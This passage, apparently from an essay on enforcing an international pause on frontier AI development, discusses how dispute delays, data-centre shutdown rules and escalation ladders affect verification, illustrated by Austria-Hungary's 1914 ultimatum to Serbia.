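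A delay matters more when there is less time to respond. In Gan's model, a follower needs 12 months to catch a paused leader, so two months of argument would use up a sixth of that time. After two years of pause, the follower needs only 5.7 months, and the same delay would use up more than a third. Procedures that were safe at the start of an agreement can therefore become dangerous later unless the deadlines get shorter.

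One remedy is to stop the suspected activity during the dispute. If a host had to cut the power to a disputed data centre until inspectors had seen it, a cheat would gain nothing by stalling, and an innocent host would have a reason to let them in quickly. A shutdown would be expensive for a busy commercial site, so the accuser should pay if the suspicion turns out to be false. A shutdown rule works only when the accuser knows where the site is.

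Another option is to agree in advance what happens when a government misses a deadline. It would make sense to move up one step, from questions to an inspection or from a refused inspection to limited sanctions. Going straight to an attack would treat a delay as proof of guilt, although an innocent government may also delay to protect its secrets.

Deadlines can also serve an accuser who has already decided on war. In July 1914, after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands. Serbia accepted most of them but refused to let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in the investigation inside Serbia. Austria-Hungary declared war three days after receiving the reply.
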